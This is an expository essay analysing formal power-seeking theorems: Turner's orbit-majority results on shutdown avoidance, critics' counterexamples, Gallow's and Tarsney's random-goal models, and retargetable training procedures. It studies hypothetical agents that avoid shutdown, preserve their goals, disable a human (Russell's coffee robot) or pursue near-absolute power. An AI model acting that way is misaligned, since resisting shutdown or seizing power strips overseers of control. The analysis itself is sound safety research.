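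Shutdown is a terminal state, so an agent must avoid it to end up anywhere else. The paper's main result on shutdown follows from this. If the agent has some other state it can stay in, then for any reward function, at least as many of its permuted versions make avoiding shutdown optimal as make accepting it optimal.

The corollary applies equally to any other end state. As Turner and colleagues note, a robot maximising average reward also tends not to idle for ever at the exact centre of a room, although it may well pass through. By the same reasoning, it tends not to settle into any one specific arrangement in which it controls the world. Shutdown differs from these states because the robot cannot pass through it on the way to another.

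The authors also suggest that, by Proposition 6.9, optimal policies tend to avoid immediately breaking a vase in a room, since an intact vase leaves more options open. But an optimal policy may still break the vase later. Suppose the robot can end up in any of ten positions, each with the vase intact or broken, and that all 20 rewards differ. For half of the reward functions in every such orbit, the best end state has a broken vase.

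### How little "most" requires

In the three-state Pac-Man example, "most" means two thirds, but the definition requires only "at least as many", so it allows an even split. If a corridor forks into two identical branches, then left ≥most right and right ≥most left are both true.

Ties count for neither side. Suppose the utilities are 10, 10 and 0. The orbit has three members, and in two of them death ties with a fruit for the best outcome. Only one member strictly favours survival, but none strictly favours death, so survival still has an orbit majority. Ties matter in practice because people who write reward functions by hand often give many states the same number, such as 0. When two policies tie, the theorems do not predict which one the agent will follow.

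Claims that each hold for most of an orbit also need not hold jointly for most of it. In the table above, the cherry beats death in three of the six rows, and so does the apple, so each fruit passes the test against death. But both fruits beat death in only two rows. Turner and colleagues make the same point in a footnote about their rankings of states by POWER. Each pairwise ranking holds for most distributions, but the rankings may not all hold together for most distributions.

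According to another footnote, "most" gives each member of an orbit equal weight, although people may be more likely to specify some members than others. In the distribution with the wider range for death, from 0 to 2, death is the best outcome with probability 2/3. In each of the other two members of the orbit, it is best with probability 1/6. Survival is therefore more likely to be optimal in two of the three members, as the theorem requires. But if the first member describes how designers actually choose rewards, dying is Pac-Man's best outcome two times out of three.

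*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* accepts that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but argues that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but the theorems cannot establish it, because they contain no model of the designers. Turner said in comments on his follow-up post, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, that he was not trying to make claims about which variants people are likely to specify. The post also notes that many permuted reward functions may be impossible to express in practice. For example, a designer who rewards an agent for its score has no simple way to write a function that gives 10 to one arbitrary screen arrangement and 0 to another with the same score.

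The definition is demanding in one respect, because it covers every orbit, so a designer can't find a family of reward functions in which all the permuted versions accept shutdown. It also yields real probabilities when the rewards of different states are independent and identically distributed. Permuting such a distribution leaves it unchanged, so its orbit has only one member, and the inequality must hold for that member.

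Turner and Tadepalli give a quantitative version of the definition, which replaces "at least as many" with "at least n times as many". The original definition is the case n = 1. Leaving ties aside, the favoured option wins in at least n/(n + 1) of each orbit. The follow-up post derives such a bound when n separate copies of the smaller set of options fit inside the larger one. In Pac-Man, one copy of death fits into the cherry and another into the apple, so n = 2 and the bound is 2/3. With two ways to die and 51 ways to survive, 25 separate copies fit, so at least 25/26 of each orbit favours survival. Turner conjectured that the true share in such a case is 51/53, which is slightly larger. When all 53 rewards differ and the agent can pick any end state, this follows by symmetry, since each end state is the best one equally often.

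The numbers still depend on what counts as a separate end state. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked what happens if Pac-Man shows the same game-over screen however the game ends. Turner agreed that agents maximising average reward would then have no particular tendency to stay alive, because every route leads to the same state. The majority would reverse if a dying Pac-Man could choose among four farewell messages and each counted as its own end state. There would then be four end states for death and two for survival, so two thirds of each orbit with six different rewards would favour death.

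The follow-up post notes that multiplying both counts by the same number doesn't change the bound, so one way to die against ten ways to live gives the same bound as two against twenty. A commenter objected that a model might describe one part of the world in much more detail than another. Turner agreed, and called his treatment the start of a theory. The problem resembles choosing whether to measure cubes by side length or by volume, since a count of end states also needs a reason for dividing up the world one way rather than another.

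### Orbit majority, measure and category

The answer is different under the stronger notions of "almost all" than under the orbit majority. With three end states, a reward function is a point in three-dimensional space. Suppose death's reward exceeds that of the better fruit by m > 0. If each reward changes by less than m/2, death still has the highest reward. The reward functions that make death strictly optimal therefore form a nonempty open set, which includes (10, 5, 0).

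A nonempty open set contains a ball, which has positive volume, so the set isn't null. It isn't meagre either, because its complement would then be dense by Baire's theorem and would have to meet the ball, which lies inside the set. Survival is therefore optimal neither for almost all reward functions in the sense of measure nor for generic ones in the sense of topology. The same argument works in any finite environment where the agent can shut itself down, starting from the reward function that gives 1 to shutdown and 0 to everything else.

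The exceptional set, where death has the highest reward, has probability 1/3 if the three rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, because each is equally likely to be the highest. For rewards uniform between 0 and 1, we can also calculate this directly. If death has reward g, both fruits have lower rewards with probability g², and the average of g² over the interval is 1/3.

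| Sense of "most" | What it requires | Does survival qualify in the three-state example? |
|---|---|---|
| Orbit majority | In every orbit, at least as many members favour survival as favour death | Yes |
| Twofold orbit majority | In every orbit, at least twice as many do | Yes |
| Probability above one half, with independent, identically distributed continuous rewards | A random reward function favours survival more often than not | Yes, with probability 2/3 |
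| Full measure | The exceptions form a null set | No. They fill a third of the unit cube |
| Comeagre | The exceptions form a meagre set | No. They contain a ball |

Adding more ways to survive makes the exceptions rarer, but they still form an open set with positive measure. If a million end states require survival and one does not, shutdown is best for about one random reward function in a million. Zador's phrase "a set of measure 0" would therefore be wrong here even for very rare behaviour, and a pessimist would be equally wrong to apply it to the reward functions for which shutdown is best. Anyone who specifies such a reward function also has some room for error, because small mistakes in the numbers do not change the agent's choice. The permutations represent a different kind of mistake, which is assigning the rewards to the wrong states.

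Reward functions with ties between end states, by contrast, form a set that is both null and meagre, so a random draw from a continuous distribution almost never produces one. Hand-written reward functions contain many ties, although this result makes ties look negligible.

Neither full measure nor orbit majority implies the other. A property can have full measure and still fail throughout an orbit. For example, almost all reward functions give three different rewards to the three end states, but no member of the orbit of (10, 10, 0) does. A property that holds for an orbit majority cannot fail throughout an orbit, but it can fail for up to half of every orbit.

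### When seeking POWER is a detour

The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal policies seek it, even though POWER measures how well an agent can do on average. Turner and colleagues prove this in an appendix to the paper, using an environment with rewards that are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east leads to a state with POWER 2/3, but going north is optimal with probability only 1/3, compared with 2/3 for going north-east.

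A small environment with these figures shows how this can happen. Going north takes the agent to a state X. From X it can go to Y, and from Y to Z, and it can stay in any of the three forever. Going north-east takes it directly to Y, from which it can reach Z but not X. At X the agent has three places to stay, which gives POWER 3/4, and at Y it has two, which gives 2/3. When γ is close to 1, going north is worthwhile only if X has the highest reward of the three, which happens a third of the time, because otherwise passing through X only delays the agent by a step.

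In the AXRP interview, Turner compared this to a person who can teleport to every place on Earth except one. An upgrade that takes one extra step would add the last place and slightly increase the person's power, but most people want to go somewhere else and would rather go there at once.

The power-seeking result therefore applies most directly at a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run options and one set contains a copy of the other. The action with more options tends both to be optimal and to seek POWER. The choice between dying and surviving is a fork, because a dead agent can't reach any of the options that a living one can. Gathering money or computing power often looks more like the upgrade, since an agent can pursue many goals without the extra resources and acquiring them takes time. Turner and colleagues predict that agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate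 resources at the expense of others, but they present this as a conjecture extrapolated from the theorems.

### Cycles, reversible actions and chance

Critics of the paper argued online that its informal summaries make the theorems sound more widely applicable than they are. The theorems apply only if the larger set of options contains an exact copy of the smaller one, so having more options is not enough. The critics focused on environments with cycles, reversible actions or randomness, where such a copy is often missing.

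One of their examples has five states in a row. The last is shutdown, and at each of the others the agent can stay or move forward. With independent, uniform rewards and γ = 1, the first state has POWER 5/6 and the second 4/5, so moving forward gives up POWER. But the best of the five states lies ahead with probability 4/5, so moving forward is usually optimal. Turner replied that the theorem still correctly describes where agents end up, since shutdown is the best final state for only one reward function in five. Both sides were right, because a tendency to avoid ending in shutdown is compatible with giving up options at nearly every step. Staying and moving forward don't form a fork, since most of the same states remain reachable either way.

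Reversible actions cause a related difficulty. If an agent can undo an action, its long-run options are the same before and after. The paper proves that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. When γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. The theory is therefore much more informative about death than about buying something the agent could sell again.

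A copy also has to match the lengths of cycles. Suppose that a robot, once switched off, cycles forever through three status lights, while a robot that stays on can settle in any of a thousand states but has no cycle of length three. No swap of states turns the three-light cycle into a single resting state, so neither Theorem 6.13 nor Corollary 6.14 applies. Staying on is still almost always optimal when rewards are independent and uniform, because the average reward of the three lights exceeds the reward of the best of the thousand states less than once in ten million draws. The theorems' conditions are therefore sufficient for the tendency but not necessary.

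Randomness is the most serious of these restrictions. The theorems formally cover environments with chance events, but the copy has to reproduce the probabilities exactly, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge can be hard when the randomness is irregular. Pac-Man qualifies because its ghosts move at random only while they cannot kill the player. If a deadly ghost moved at random, the player could not be certain of reaching any particular end state, and Corollary 6.14 would no longer apply.

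Russell's coffee robot also falls outside the theorems. Its situation can be modeled with three end states: coffee delivered with the human active, coffee delivered with the human disabled, and robot switched off. If the robot fetches the coffee at once, it delivers it with the human active with probability 0.95 and is switched off with probability 0.05. If it disables the human, it is certain to deliver the coffee with the human disabled. No permutation of states turns a certain outcome into a 95-to-5 gamble, or the reverse.

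A direct calculation shows that disabling the human is better with probability exactly 1/2 if the three rewards are independent and uniform and only the long-run average counts. There is no tendency either way, because the robot has nothing to choose between if it survives. Suppose instead that it can choose between two drinks, with a separate end state for each combination of drink and the human's condition. Disabling the human is then better with a probability of about 52 per cent when the risk of shutdown is 5 per cent, and 62.5 per cent when the risk is 50 per cent. When shutdown is certain, the probability is 2/3, as in Pac-Man. The tendency grows smoothly with the risk, but the theorems apply only when shutdown is certain.

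This fits Turner's reply to the objection. He told AXRP that changing a transition probability by 0.0001 should not make the conclusion disappear, and that he suspected a weaker form of it would survive. The follow-up post sketches an argument that, for uniformly distributed rewards, the probability that an option is optimal should change only gradually as the available visit distributions change. He had not proved this in general. The argument helps most where the original majority is large. An environment close to one with a 99 per cent majority should still have a large majority, but a small disturbance can tip an even split in either direction. A deadly ghost that moves at random changes transition probabilities by far more than 0.0001, so an argument about small disturbances doesn't cover that case.

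All of these results also assume that the agent follows an optimal policy and can observe the full state of its environment. For these reasons, Turner told AXRP that the paper should not, by itself, change anyone's estimate of real-world risk very much. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how far such theorems bear on that risk. In May 2023, Turner added a harsher note to his follow-up post, describing it as "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He argued that real policies are not optimal and that reward functions are not an agent's goals, since rewards in training mostly serve to adjust a network's parameters.

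## Agents with randomly chosen goals

The theorems on optimal policies count reward functions within orbits, and they usually need one set of options to contain an exact copy of another. Two philosophers, J. Dmitri Gallow and Christian Tarsney, have since asked more directly how likely an agent with randomly drawn goals is to choose one option over another. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility, which means that it chooses the option whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by their probabilities. This turns a claim about "most goals" into a claim about probability, but they must first specify how the goals are drawn.

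### How Gallow draws an agent's desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) divides Bostrom's thesis into the claim that power, technology and resources are useful to have and the claim that it is rational to pursue them. The first could be true without the second. Gallow notes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway. Thorstad draws the same distinction, noting that money would serve many of his goals but that he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. Gallow tests the claim about pursuit because only that claim predicts what an agent will do.

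He grants, for the sake of argument, that an AI's desires are like a random sample from all possible desires unless someone designs them carefully. He represents desires by a function D that gives a number to every possible world, meaning every way that things could turn out. The draw has to meet three conditions:

- The expected value of D is the same number, μ, at every world.
- At each world, D is as likely to exceed μ by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
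- The values at different worlds are independent, so learning how much the agent likes one world gives no information about how much it likes another.

For most of his results, Gallow also assumes that a world includes the agent's own choice. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π might dislike taking a break to seize resources, and a model that left out the break could not represent that dislike. When worlds are this detailed, each available act is the best one according to infinitely many possible desires. This is only an existence claim, and Gallow points out that it does not count against a thesis about what is likely.

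Gallow's next result does concern likelihood. For any two acts in a one-off decision, random desires are exactly as likely to favour the first over the second as the reverse, even if one act is seizing a power station and the other is dancing. This is because any set of desires can be reflected about the mean, so that a world with value μ + 3 gets the value μ − 3. Under Gallow's conditions, the reflected desires are just as probable as the originals, and they reverse every preference between acts.

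With three or more acts, the odds of being the best one can differ. Gallow shows this for desires that follow independent normal distributions (bell curves) with the same mean and spread. The spread of an act's expected utility is then proportional to

‖P_A‖ = √(the sum of P_A(W)² over all worlds W),

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if the agent chooses A. An act that is certain to produce one particular world scores 1, and an act that could produce any of 100 worlds with equal probability scores 0.1. Averaging over many worlds brings expected utility close to μ, whereas a single world can lie far above or below it. An act with a predictable result is therefore more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst. Gallow calls this a bias towards leaving less to chance.

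The bias is usually modest. In Gallow's illustration, the probabilities that each of three acts is best are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. If instead one act has a certain result and each of the other two is a fair coin toss between two worlds, the certain act is best with a probability of about 37 per cent, and each of the others with about 32 per cent. No act's probability of being best can exceed 50 per cent, because the agent is only 50 per cent likely to prefer it to any one rival. Gallow also proves a lower limit of 1/2^(n − 1) for n acts, so with three acts each probability lies between 25 and 50 per cent.

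Gallow uses "bias" to mean only that the probability exceeds 1/n. He compares this to asking someone for a number between one and one billion. People like round numbers, so they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either.

### Keeping options and keeping desires

Gallow finds a much larger effect in decisions with several stages. Suppose an agent sees one prize a day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are 100 prizes and the agent's desires for them are independent draws from the same distribution, the first prize has a 1 per cent chance of being the best, so the agent has a 99 per cent chance of waiting on the first day. The same reasoning applies in Pac-Man, where survival is favoured because it leaves more end states reachable.

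This bias towards keeping later choices open appears under both theories of rational planning that Gallow considers. A resolute agent picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it, and 99 of the 100 plans begin by waiting. A sophisticated agent predicts what it would choose later, so it compares the first prize with the best of the remaining 99. The two agents wait equally often in this game, but Gallow sees no reason to expect the bias to be equally strong for both in general.

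The same reasoning implies a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its present desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. If it cares only about getting a or b, changing its desires is never better than keeping them. If it also cares whether its desires change, it compares the world in which it changes and gets a with the better of the two worlds in which it doesn't change. If the values it assigns to the three worlds are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3.

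Gallow does not claim that this holds in every decision. He describes an agent that has two buttons and wants only to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing it makes the agent want to press the right button instead, and pressing the right button restores the original desire. The agent can't press the left button even once without changing its desires, so it has no reason to preserve them.

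Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Abandoning a goal usually makes the agent less likely to achieve it. But they argue that the agent is never failing to take the means to an end it has, because once it abandons the goal, it no longer has that goal. Gallow's calculation relies on the standard assumption that an agent judges a change of desires by its current desires. Anyone who accepts the timing argument as a description of how AI systems will behave would have to drop that assumption, and the figure of 2/3 would no longer follow.

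### The rest of Bostrom's list

Bostrom also listed survival, cognitive enhancement, technology and resources. Gallow finds no general bias towards any of them, because none reliably leaves less to chance or opens up more choices. An agent can't easily foresee what it will do after enhancing its own cognition, which if anything counts against enhancement. Acquiring resources takes time, so an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to pursue them.

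An agent with randomly chosen desires need not favour survival, even though a dead agent makes no more choices. Gallow's example is a repeated offer of Russian roulette. At each stage the agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play, with a one-in-six chance of death and the same choice again if it survives. Suppose there are at most two rounds, and the agent's desires about the different ways the game can end are independent and normally distributed, all with the same mean and spread. The agent then plays at least once with a probability of about 64 per cent, because playing in the first round gives it a five-in-six chance of another choice, while the safe option leaves it nothing further to decide.

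Gallow is just as doubtful that these biases favour eliminating humanity. Humans might threaten the agent's later choices, but interacting with other deliberating agents also gives it decisions to make, so it could face fewer decisions in a world without humans. Even if eliminating humanity made the world more predictable, people's response to the attempt would be hard to predict. Thorstad relies on this argument when he objects that a preference for keeping options open need not lead an agent to disempower anyone. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that an agent may want power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction. They compare AI systems to states, which may seek power without destroying all their competitors because they care at least a little about people elsewhere.

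Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is "mostly false" because, for most of the means on the list, there are decisions in which a random agent is no more likely to pursue them than not. This existence claim refutes the view that agents tend to pursue these means in every situation, but Bostrom claimed only that they do so in a wide range of situations. Gallow says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions an agent could face. His "most" is therefore well defined for desires but not for situations, so it can't establish whether the roulette game is typical.

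### Whole plans and first moves

Jeremy Gillen, commenting on the draft of Gallow's paper, argued that we can infer little about power-seeking from the even odds between any two acts when the acts are long plans. He compared a plan consisting of a million small changes to the world with a plan that first improves the agent's technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. An agent with random desires may well be equally likely to prefer either plan. But there are vast numbers of plans of each type, and the best plan overall could still nearly always begin with the improvement. Instrumental convergence depends on how likely the agent is to take that first step.

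The prize game shows why this objection is correct. The plan "take the first prize" has even odds of beating any other single plan, yet 99 times out of 100 the best plan starts by waiting. Before Gillen put the objection in this form, Gallow had told him that two biases push in opposite directions when an agent considers plans that seek power. An early move that opens up more choices belongs to more plans, but those plans may also be less predictable, and Gallow did not know which effect would be stronger. Gillen therefore suggested removing both effects from his example by making the environment deterministic and keeping the number of available actions the same.

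Whether the improvement is then worth making depends on how the goals vary. In a smaller example, an agent has eleven moves to turn a dial that starts at 0. Each move turns the dial up or down by 1, but if the agent spends its first move on an upgrade, each of the other ten moves turns the dial by 10.

| How the agent's goals vary | Probability that upgrading is best |
|---|---|
| Each complete sequence of moves has its own independent utility | 33 per cent |
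| Each final position has its own independent utility | 48 per cent |
| The agent wants the dial as close as possible to a random target between −100 and 100 | 85 per cent |

The first two rows assume that all the utilities come from the same continuous distribution. The agent has 2,048 sequences and 12 final positions without the upgrade, and 1,024 sequences and 11 final positions with it. The upgrade lets the agent move the dial much further but gives it slightly fewer places to stop. Greater reach is valuable only if nearby positions have similar utilities, as in the third row.

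Other commenters on the draft objected to Gallow's independence condition because they expected agents to value similar worlds similarly. One suggested a Gaussian process, a kind of random function that can give nearby points similar values. Gallow answered that he had used the most natural distribution he could think of and asked critics which one they would use instead. That is a fair request, but independence is far from neutral, because it implies that knowing how much an agent values a world with a billion paperclips would not help predict how much it values a world with a billion and one.

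### Tarsney's random agents

Tarsney doesn't require independence. He models a decision as a tree that branches at the agent's choices and at chance events, and in which every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes, at least three. From any point in the tree, the agent can choose among a set of lotteries, which are the probability distributions over outcomes that its possible strategies would produce. It values its situation at that point by the best lottery available there. A utility function gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1, and Tarsney counts it as randomly generated if its probability distribution is:

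- symmetric, so that swapping utilities between outcomes does not change how probable an assignment is;
- regular, so that every set of utility functions with positive volume has positive probability;
- almost surely non-uniform, so that the probability of equal utilities for all outcomes is zero.

Many distributions meet these conditions, and Tarsney asks what is true under all of them. He calls a ranking of situations weakly convergent if a random agent choosing between two situations is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one. The ranking is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Agents break ties at random.

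Tarsney then defines four ways in which one situation can give an agent more power than another.

| Power relation | When the first situation gives more power than the second | What Tarsney proves |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers all the same lotteries and at least one more | Proposition 1: strictly but not absolutely convergent |
| Interiority | Its set of lotteries extends beyond the other set in every direction | Proposition 2: absolutely convergent |
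| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds once the outcomes in the second set have been relabelled | Proposition 3: neither strictly nor absolutely convergent; the version that allows equal sets is weakly convergent |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds once the outcomes in the second set have been relabelled | Proposition 4: strictly but not absolutely convergent |

The proof for inclusion relies on the fact that an agent with more lotteries to choose from can do at least as well. For some utility functions, one of the added lotteries is strictly better than all those in the smaller set, and it stays better if the utilities change slightly, so these functions have positive probability. When the agent is indifferent between the two sets, it is equally likely to choose either, so overall it is more likely to choose the larger one.

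But the margin can be very small. Suppose an agent can pick x or y in one situation, and x, y or z in another. With independent continuous utilities, z is best a third of the time and the agent is indifferent otherwise, so it chooses the larger set with probability 2/3. Suppose instead that 99 per cent of agents have utilities of exactly 0, 1 and 1 in random order, and the other 1 per cent have independent uniform utilities. The 99 per cent are always indifferent, because both sets contain an outcome worth 1. A random agent then chooses the larger set with a probability of about 50.2 per cent. This distribution meets all three of Tarsney's conditions, so strict convergence guarantees a majority but not one of any particular size.

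### What it takes to get probability one

Interiority is the only one of the four relations that predicts a random agent's choice with probability 1. Starting from its best lottery in the weaker situation, an agent in the stronger situation can move a little probability in any direction, including from a worse outcome to a better one. Every agent therefore gains unless its utility function gives every outcome the same value. With three outcomes, these exceptions form the diagonal of a cube, which is both null and meagre, so the result holds for almost all utility functions in every sense that the theorems on orbits do not establish.

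The advantage can be small. Suppose an agent faces a fixed lottery in which three outcomes each have a probability of 1/3. If it could instead raise any one outcome to 40 per cent, leaving 30 per cent for each of the others, interiority would hold and practically every random agent would do so.

However, even an enormous advantage can fail the test. Suppose one situation lets the agent give any one of the outcomes x, y and z a probability of 99 per cent, with 0.5 per cent left for each of the other two, while the alternative is a fair coin toss between x and y. An agent that assigns utility 1 to x and y and 0 to z expects 1 from the coin toss but at most 0.995 from the first situation, where z always has at least a 0.5 per cent chance. Interiority can never hold if the weaker situation includes a lottery that rules out some outcome. Tarsney accepts that most real choices involve trade-offs,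 so inclusion and interiority will rarely, if ever, rank an agent's actual options.

Tarsney argues that both relations are still useful as idealisations, much as economists learn from infinitely repeated games. In his example, if an agent dies, the world continues without it and only one lottery remains. A living agent could perhaps produce the same lottery by doing nothing, and many others by acting. On these assumptions, survival is always superior by inclusion and usually by interiority, so nearly every random agent would choose it. In the three-state version of Pac-Man, survival was optimal with a probability of only 2/3, because death was a separate end state that an agent could value for its own sake. In Tarsney's example, the agent's death matters only through its effects on everything else.

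A similar argument applies to information. An agent can always ignore free information and act as it would have done without it, so free information never shrinks the set of lotteries. An agent that knows it will choose well can also value an enhancement without knowing what it will then choose, which addresses Gallow's worry that the results of enhancement are hard to foresee. It is less clear that money, energy and computing power satisfy interiority, because they do so only if they help with every possible end, an assumption that Tarsney calls quite a bit of idealisation.

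Gallow objected that if power just means an ability to pursue one's ends that requires no sacrifice, it is trivially useful, as birthday candles would be if they required no sacrifice. Tarsney replies that his relations also have implications for what an agent would give up. If a better position is superior by interiority, any agent with preferences will accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach it, provided the risk is small enough. How small depends on the agent's utilities, which the theorem does not specify.

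### Relabelled outcomes

Inclusion requires the larger set to contain the same lotteries as the smaller one. The permuted relations drop this requirement by treating outcomes as interchangeable, as an orbit majority does with states. Tarsney shows with three outcomes that the extra options may then not make an agent more likely to choose the larger set. Going up gives the three outcomes probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones, so going down gives more power by permuted inclusion. Yet an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second goes up, and one with the opposite preference goes down. Each preference is equally likely, so the agent is as likely to go up as down, despite the additional lottery.

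Permuted interiority avoids this by requiring room on every side of the relabelled set. Some utility functions that would otherwise be evenly balanced then favour the larger set, which is enough for a strict majority. An agent may still choose the smaller set if it is better suited to reaching the outcome the agent wants most, so the probability of choosing the larger set stays below 1.

### Why no complete ranking works

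All four relations leave many pairs of situations unranked. Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that if we know only that the distribution meets his three conditions, no ranking that covers every pair can predict which situation a random agent is more likely to choose. A measure of power that gives each situation a single number would rank every pair, so it can't make this prediction either.

With three outcomes, the proof compares two kinds of influence. In one situation, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others.

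| Agent | Utilities | Eliminating an outcome | Boosting an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5 |
| Hard to please | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The easily pleased agent prefers to eliminate because it wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent prefers to boost because it wants the one good outcome. If the best outcome is worth 1, the worst 0 and the middle one m, eliminating is better exactly when m is greater than 1/3.

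If the three utilities are independent and uniform, a random agent chooses to eliminate with probability 2/3. If 99 per cent of agents are instead hard to please, with each outcome equally likely to be the good one, and the other 1 per cent have uniform utilities, the probability falls to about 0.7 per cent. If the 99 per cent are easily pleased, it rises to about 99.7 per cent. All of these distributions meet Tarsney's conditions, so whichever situation a ranking puts first, nearly every agent chooses the other under some permitted distribution.

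Tarsney considers one natural measure of power, the highest probability the agent can give to an event, averaged over all possible events. In this example it is about 0.69 for eliminating and 0.65 for boosting. The measure gives the wrong prediction for a population of hard-to-please agents, even though its ranking of the two situations by power looks reasonable.

The same problem arises with Russell's coffee robot. The version with two drinks has five end states, and the following results hold for any risk of shutdown strictly between 0 and 1. If the robot values one randomly chosen end state at 1 and the rest at 0, it fetches the drink at once in three cases out of five, because disabling the human would rule out the state it wants. If it instead values one randomly chosen end state at 0 and the rest at 1, it disables the human with a probability of 60 per cent, if ties are split evenly.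 So even the direction of the tendency depends on whether typical agents are satisfied with most outcomes or only a few, which symmetry between outcomes cannot settle.

### Near-absolute power

It is easier to predict whether an agent will seek power when the power at stake is close to total. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser can do better than this, whatever its utilities, and both agents in the last table would get 1. Because expected utility changes gradually with the available lotteries, being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is nearly as attractive.

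An agent still has to weigh this prize against the risk of failing. Suppose that the three outcomes are equally likely if the agent does nothing, and that it gets its worst outcome if it tries for absolute power and fails. A hard-to-please agent expects a value of 1/3 from doing nothing, so it tries if its chance of success is above 1/3. An easily pleased agent expects 2/3, so it needs a chance above 2/3. If the chance of success were 50 per cent, only the hard-to-please agent would try. Both would try if it were 90 per cent.

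Tarsney concludes that if future AI agents have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, most of them will find it tempting, unless their prospects are already very good or they would have to give up a great deal to pursue it. If their world is more like the present one, where even the most powerful people control only part of what happens and pursuing power is risky, instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what they will do. On this argument, the prediction depends less on an agent's goals than on how capable it is and how strong its rivals are.

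In Tarsney's sense of power, one agent can also have more without others having less. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any toppings another suggests. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents that want different things and will not defer to each other have to compete, but Tarsney leaves open when seeking power for oneself means taking it from others.

An agent might also dislike seeking power as such. No ranking could then be absolutely convergent, because a strong enough aversion can outweigh any gain. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion to power-seeking is no more likely than an attraction to it, so a weaker tendency might remain. But an agent that likes or dislikes seeking power as such cares about how an outcome came about as well as the outcome itself. If we therefore count each route to an outcome as a separate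 outcome, as Gallow recommends, different choices never lead to the same lottery. Inclusion and interiority then cannot hold, and at most the relations that allow relabelling still apply.

Tarsney asks only what follows from ignorance about AI agents' goals. He does not argue that real agents' goals will be randomly generated, or nearly so. Real agents might predictably have values that disincline them to seek power, or that make their power harmless. He says that predicting a choice between unranked options can require substantial information about the process that produced them. A critic in the comments on Gallow's draft went further and rejected the idea of a random goal as arbitrary at best. The critic thinks the only non-arbitrary measure over goals comes from the training procedures developers actually use.

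## From optimal agents to training procedures

The results so far describe agents that already have a goal and pursue it perfectly, but AI developers do not build such agents directly. In reinforcement learning, they choose a reward function and a training method, and training adjusts a neural network's parameters so that the network earns more reward. The trained network may still perform badly, or it may perform well while pursuing something other than the reward.

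Training can fail to find an optimal policy, or it can find a policy that works only in situations like those in training. Both have happened in video games. DQN, a learning algorithm that DeepMind published in 2015, scored zero in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, although far better policies exist. In CoinRun, a game that rewards the player for reaching a coin, researchers trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the far end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. We can't predict what either agent will do from a theorem about which policies are optimal for most reward functions.

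Turner and Tadepalli responded by dropping the assumption that the agent is optimal. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) still assumed a goal-directed agent but counted only the goals that fit its behaviour in training.

### Retargetable procedures

Turner and Tadepalli consider any procedure that takes a setting θ and chooses an outcome, possibly at random. The setting can be a utility function, a reward function or a number. Let p(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure chooses an outcome in the set A. In the three-state version of Pac-Man, A contains only death, and a second set, B, contains the cherry and the apple.

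A procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if there is a single permutation φ such that, for every setting θ,

if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φθ) < p(B | φθ).

Here φθ is the setting after the permutation. If such a φ exists, B has an orbit majority over A.

A procedure is n-fold retargetable if, for each orbit, there are n permutations that meet three conditions:

- Each permutation turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B.
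- The permuted settings are all ones that the procedure can take.
- Two different permutations never produce the same setting, even when they start from different ones.

Theorem 3.6 of the paper states that every orbit then contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A. If k settings in an orbit favour A, the first permutation turns them into k different settings that favour B, because a permutation never sends two settings to the same one. Each of the other permutations does the same, and the third condition keeps the groups from overlapping, so the orbit contains at least nk settings that favour B.

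In Pac-Man, there are six ways to rank death, the cherry and the apple by utility, and two of them put death first. Swapping death's utility with the cherry's turns those two into the rankings that put the cherry first, and swapping it with the apple's turns them into the rankings that put the apple first, so n = 2.

The third condition prevents double counting. Suppose a procedure has six settings and chooses A on settings 1, 2 and 3 and B on settings 4, 5 and 6. One permutation swaps 1 with 4, 2 with 5 and 3 with 6. Another swaps 1 with 5, 2 with 6 and 3 with 4. Both turn the three settings that favour A into the same three settings that favour B. Without the third condition, the theorem would wrongly imply that twice as many settings favour B as favour A.

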